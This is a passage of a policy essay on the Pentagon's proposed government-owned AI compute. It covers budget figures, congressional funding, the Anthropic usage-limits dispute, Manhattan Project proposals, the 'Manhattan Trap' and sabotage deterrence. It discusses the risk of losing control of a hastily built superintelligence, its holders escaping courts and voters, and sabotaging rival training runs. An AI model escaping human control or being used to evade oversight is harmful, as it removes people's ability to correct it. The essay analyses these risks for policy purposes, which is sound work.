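| AI supercomputers and chips | 29.5 |
| Building and modernising data centres, including power, cooling and secure rooms | 12.3 |
| Related equipment, such as modular data centres, cables and encryption devices | 4.2 |
| Total | 46.0 |

Adding up the budget items supports this reading. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests a total of $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomous systems. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, counts $53.6 billion of that for drones and $46 billion for AI infrastructure, which leaves $2.9 billion. The two further items RIA Novosti lists, $2.4 billion for secret programmes of "AI deterrence" and $0.5 billion for AI projects in military operations, add up to exactly this remainder.

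The division between buildings and chips is less certain. The Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026) describes the $29.5 billion as paying for both building the data centres and buying their first chips.

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports a new $4.2 billion budget line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, with no breakdown. The amount matches the "related equipment" in the table, so it is probably the same money, and adding it to the $46 billion would count it twice.

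The budget papers contain little about what happens after the first purchase. The budget line that would receive the $29.5 billion has only $1.2 billion of regular funding planned for 2028 to 2031, to cover all the equipment it pays for. Other accounts would pay for electricity and staff, but AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Replacing a tenth of the equipment each year would require nearly $3 billion a year that the Pentagon has not yet planned for.

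### A request that Congress has not funded

Congress normally funds the armed forces through yearly spending bills, which need some votes from both parties in the Senate. The administration wants to fund the AI Arsenal through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) says this keeps increases in defence spending from being "taken hostage by Democrats" who want more money for other things. The regular budget contains nothing for the AI Arsenal, so all $29.5 billion depends on a $350 billion reconciliation bill.

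Some of the president's party disliked the method. House appropriators, who write the spending bills, called it "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reports. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says one-time money is a poor way to pay for things the forces will need every year. It also criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

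The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into its regular spending bill. MeriTalk's account lists missile defence, drones and munitions among the bill's beneficiaries, but does not mention the AI Arsenal. To add the full $46 billion without raising the total, Congress would have to cut about 4 per cent from everything else.

By early December the reconciliation bill looked unlikely to pass. The Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and would take over on 3 January. Senate Republicans passed a resolution on 10 November urging a bill before then, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Republicans still disagreed over the bill's size and that outgoing members might not turn up to vote. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence spending, said Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation,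 according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

None of the twelve regular bills had become law by 30 November either (IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*), and the temporary law funding the government was due to expire on 11 December. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader took a first step towards a package combining temporary funding with the yearly defence policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026)). The White House budget office was planning for temporary funding until 31 March 2027 (Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026)).

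Temporary funding would not start the AI Arsenal, because it normally continues existing programmes and excludes new ones. The White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes requested exceptions for missile defence, submarines and a new battleship, among others, but none for the AI Arsenal. The White House said that more requests would follow. For now, the AI Arsenal is still only a request, and its supporters will probably have to persuade a Democratic Congress to fund a smaller version.

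### Two programmes that have started

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is further along. He told the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, data and automated experiments to AI to speed up research. National security is one of the mission's purposes. The order gave the department 270 days to show a first working version on at least one scientific problem. By the end of 2025 the department had announced agreements with 24 companies, but these are promises to cooperate. To show that the mission speeds up research, the department would need to compare similar projects done with and without it.

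France ordered a classified AI supercomputer for its armed forces in 2024, with delivery planned for 2025. It is not connected to the internet, so French engineers can train models on classified data without sending the data to a foreign cloud. The defence ministry chose the American company HPE and the French company Orange to build it, rather than the French manufacturer Atos. France gained control over who uses the machine and what data goes into it, but still depends on foreign suppliers for the hardware. Outsiders have little basis for judging what the computer has achieved, because its work is classified.

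Venado, the secret computer at Los Alamos that runs OpenAI's models, is a clearer example of what a state-owned AI computer can do now. It shows that the arrangement works on a small scale, but not that the Pentagon needs a computer that costs tens of billions of dollars.

### The case for ownership

People who want the state to own its AI computers can argue as follows:

1. Advanced AI will decide which states are militarily powerful.
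2. A state cannot let a company's terms decide how it uses something so important.
3. Only the state can protect advanced AI from other states.
4. The state should therefore own the computers that run it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators in May 2026 that the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China in AI, and that its lead had recently grown by a few months (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). He warned that Chinese developers were copying American models by distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. A lead of a few months would be valuable if AI does decide wars, but a data centre usually takes longer than that to build. And because distillation needs only a model's answers, securing the government's computers would not stop developers from copying models that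 companies also sell to the public.

A lead in AI models also does not by itself create military power. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that commands mostly buy AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran had drained them. In June the White House requested $87.6 billion in emergency funding, none of it specifically for the AI software that the president had ordered the forces to adopt that month. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software, as he discloses, but this does not make his point wrong. If a government spent $46 billion on computing but its commands could not afford the software, much of that equipment would sit idle.

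The claim that only the state can protect advanced AI has more support, since RAND expected companies to need government help against the most capable states. But the government could give that help without owning the companies' computers. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, Congress has already told the Pentagon to write security rules for contractors that develop or host AI for it, covering dangers such as insiders and corrupted training data. Such rules could protect the copy of an AI model on a company's servers, which the AI Arsenal would not.

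Ownership gives the government control that a contract can't easily match. It can decide who enters the building, which jobs run first in a crisis, and whether civilians share the site, which matters more after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres. These are reasons to own enough computers for the most secret and urgent work, but they don't show how many are needed, and the published justification for the $29.5 billion does not include an estimate of demand.

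### The quarrel with Anthropic

The best evidence about company terms comes from a dispute in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on secret networks as part of Maven, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not agree "in good conscience", and argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend either use, but that a supplier should not limit military operations beyond what the law requires.

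The administration then tried to ban Anthropic from government work, and the company went to court. On 1 May the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight other companies. Michael said that day that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that this partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". Breaking Defense took his remarks to be aimed at Anthropic.

Michael's remedy was to have more suppliers, which seems to have worked quite well. Within about ten weeks the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, without building a data centre. But the remedy fails if every leading company insists on the same limits, or if the company that refuses has the best model. Breaking Defense also reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban. If so, at least one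 part of the government did not think the alternatives were good enough.

Owning the computers would not have settled this dispute, because Claude was already available on secret networks and the two sides disagreed about what the Pentagon could do with it. If the AI Arsenal had existed in February, the government would still have needed a licence for the model. To avoid a company's terms, it would have to train its own model, buy one outright, or use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. Michael said that working with open-source suppliers was a new effort for the department. An open-weight model on a government computer would give the Pentagon most of the independence it wants, provided the model is good enough, and running it would take far fewer chips than training a new one.

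People also disagree about who should set the limits. An elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights, so it is reasonable to object to a company vetoing a lawful operation. But a company is normally free to refuse a sale, and the law may have few rules about a new technology. Congress could resolve much of this disagreement by writing the limits into law. They would then apply to all suppliers and to any model the government trained itself, which would otherwise have no outside restrictions.

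### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want to go much further than the AI Arsenal. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission described AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental task. The AI Arsenal papers do not mention AGI. The commission wanted the government to give long contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give AI priority for scarce supplies, but it did not propose that the state own everything.

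In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large such a project could become if the United States spent 0.8 per cent of its GDP on it, the share spent on the Apollo moon programme at its peak. That would be about $244 billion a year. Epoch calculated that this could pay for computing equal to 27 million H100 chips, with 7.4 gigawatts of power, and a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

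The figures are consistent with one another. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on very short numbers. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would do

27 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations.

The power figure assumes chips much more efficient than the H100, since 7.4 gigawatts divided among 27 million is 274 watts each, and an H100 uses up to 700. The estimate shows how much computing power money and electricity could provide, but leaves open whether a model trained at this scale would be an AGI and whether the chips would keep running together. At the failure rates described earlier, a job on millions of chips would be interrupted every few seconds unless engineers could isolate the faults.

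Private companies have built much of this capacity. The largest known AI data centres held the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s in November 2026, well over half of Epoch's figure, though they belong to rival firms and are spread over many sites. A government that needed capacity quickly would therefore be tempted to pool existing computers instead of building new ones, and the main obstacle would be legal and political.

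### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between two states to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would defeat its own purpose. The states would race because they believe that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that both of them know this. Katzke and Futerman accept this belief and ask what else would follow from it.

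Winning a race to build such a system carries three dangers, all of which grow with the power the winner would gain. First, a state that saw itself losing would expect to be at its rival's mercy, so it would have a strong reason to attack before the rival finished. Second, the winner would have to control a hastily built system powerful enough to overwhelm a major military power. Third, if the winner did control it, the few people in charge might be able to ignore their own country's courts and voters.

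The effect on the choice between building and holding back can be shown with the values used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state and building alone is worth 5. Suppose that whoever builds has a chance q of losing control, which is worth 0 to everyone. Building alone is then worth 5 × (1 − q), and it is worse than mutual restraint when

5 × (1 − q) < 4, or q > 0.2.

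Once the risk is above 20 per cent, a state that is sure its rival will hold back does better to hold back too. If the rival is building anyway, joining in is still worth more than staying out (2 against 1, with both reduced by the same risk). This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the game is a Stag Hunt, and think the United States should try to build trust with China.

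People who favour racing can reply that a lead makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country only two months ahead would have no time for caution, whereas one two years ahead could slow down when it mattered. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. But a lead that makes the leader feel safe also gives the rival a reason to steal or attack, and according to Michael, the American lead is well under two years.

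A harder objection to Katzke and Futerman's argument is that governments may not share their view of the risk. An official who puts the chance of losing control at 2 per cent is still in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so is a general who thinks superintelligence is decades away and wants useful AI next year. The argument is persuasive against a race to superintelligence among people who believe in it. It applies much less to the AI Arsenal, which could be worth buying or a waste of money even if superintelligence never arrives.

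### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, also oppose a Manhattan Project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that neither China nor the United States would stand by while the other built a system that could dominate it, and that each could damage the other's project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other.

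A state would begin with spying and then secretly interfere with the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on power stations and cooling systems or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. The threat is meant to stop both sides from starting. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states can already do much of this, and want them to make the threat more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, keeping data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections.

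Critics doubt that a state could recognise the right moment. A nuclear attack is hard to miss once the weapons land, but a training run looks much like any other from outside, and better methods might let a rival reach the same result with fewer chips. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, also doubted in 2025 that sabotage would delay a determined state for long. The cost of mistakes could be high. Suppose that one large data centre in 20 is training a dangerous system, and that intelligence agencies judge each one correctly nine times in ten. On average they would identify

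1 × 0.9 = 0.9 dangerous centres and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 harmless ones,

so two-thirds of the attacks would hit the wrong target.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence does not require certainty. A government that doesn't know exactly what would provoke an attack may avoid anything that might. They also say that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to agree on rules in advance. The second reply is convincing, though limited. The uncertainty accepted in the first could make matters worse, because a state could attack over something its rival thought the vague limits permitted.

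The Pentagon's plans would make this kind of deterrence harder. Sabotage deters only if it would succeed, and the AI Arsenal would be spread over several hardened sites. If a saboteur has a 70 per cent chance of disabling any one site, the chance of disabling five independent sites is

0.7⁵ = 0.17.

A rival that could no longer rely on sabotage might accept its weaker position, build its own system faster, or strike earlier and harder. Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, both governments would therefore have to leave some of their most valuable computers open to attack. A defence ministry seems unlikely to agree to that for its own secret machines.

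### Who oversees the Pentagon's AI

If the government owns both the computers and the models, no company can object to how it uses them, so limits on that use depend more on Congress and the Pentagon's own rules. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. The committee must write a policy for evaluating and controlling very advanced AI, including AGI, develop a strategy that keeps people in charge of decisions, and assess what rival states are doing.

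Basumallik and colleagues, who study AI law, think the committee could be valuable but find it weakly equipped. It has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee closes at the end of that year. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set it up, and three months later there was no public sign that it had. The committee may well exist, since the law doesn't require an announcement.

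The same act requires a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, and requires the "major" systems to be assessed by January 2028. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year. A model that advised twenty officers in a missile-warning centre would not count, although it could do far more harm than a program that helps thousands of clerks write letters. Developers release new models several times a year, so many of those in use today will be out of use before anyone has to assess them.

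The act puts the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of this work. That office also supplies AI, including Maven, to the forces, so it will help judge its own products. It has since become the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not reflect an advance in the technology.

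The office now tells the public less about itself. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website named only two officials and that spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". The gaps may be temporary, since an unnamed source said several senior posts were empty. Journalists and outside researchers often notice problems first, but they can't ask for the names in private as members of Congress still can.

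The House Armed Services Committee's bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would set up a programme to record and investigate AI failures in the Pentagon. It would also update the policy on autonomous weapons to cover software that recommends the use of force. Michael agreed in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating", though he was thinking mainly of new threats and the lessons of the Iran war. Recording failures seems the most useful of these ideas, because the Army had early signs of the Patriot's clock error before the attack at Dhahran. The programme would have to overcome an official preference for speed. A January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Hegseth, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not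 do what its users intend.

### What the United States and China could check

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a further series of talks, Axios reported. The channel could help if one country's AI system accidentally attacked computers in the other, but it would do little to limit either side's military AI unless each could check what the other was doing.

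Computing power is the easiest part of AI to check, because training a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips could store occasional samples of the weights they were training. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips and compare the samples with the owner's account of the work.

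They would not need to visit many. Suppose that a state declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one of the offending chips is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95.

The method relies on a complete list of chips, since inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its speed would do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the size of GPT-4's, would take it

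10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 25 million seconds,

or about 290 days. It might use around 14 megawatts with its cooling, which a state could hide inside a factory. A project on the scale that Epoch describes would need 500 times as much power and would be very hard to hide. Inspection could therefore give good warning of a Manhattan Project for AI, and much less of a modest secret programme.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how a state uses its AI models or how much it has improved them. A state can use a finished model in war without new training, or improve it through better methods that need no extra chips. An agreement based on counting chips could limit the size of new models, but not how armies use existing ones.

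State ownership would also make these checks harder. A commercial data centre has customers, electricity bills and outside engineers, which all provide evidence an inspector could compare with the owner's account. The AI Arsenal's sites would be SCIFs, which exist to keep outsiders from learning what happens inside. If the United States and China both move their most capable AI into such buildings, each will find it harder to prove to the other that it is keeping an agreement. Rooms, meters or chips that an inspector could examine without seeing secrets should be designed before construction begins, and as of December 2026 Congress had not yet paid for the American buildings.
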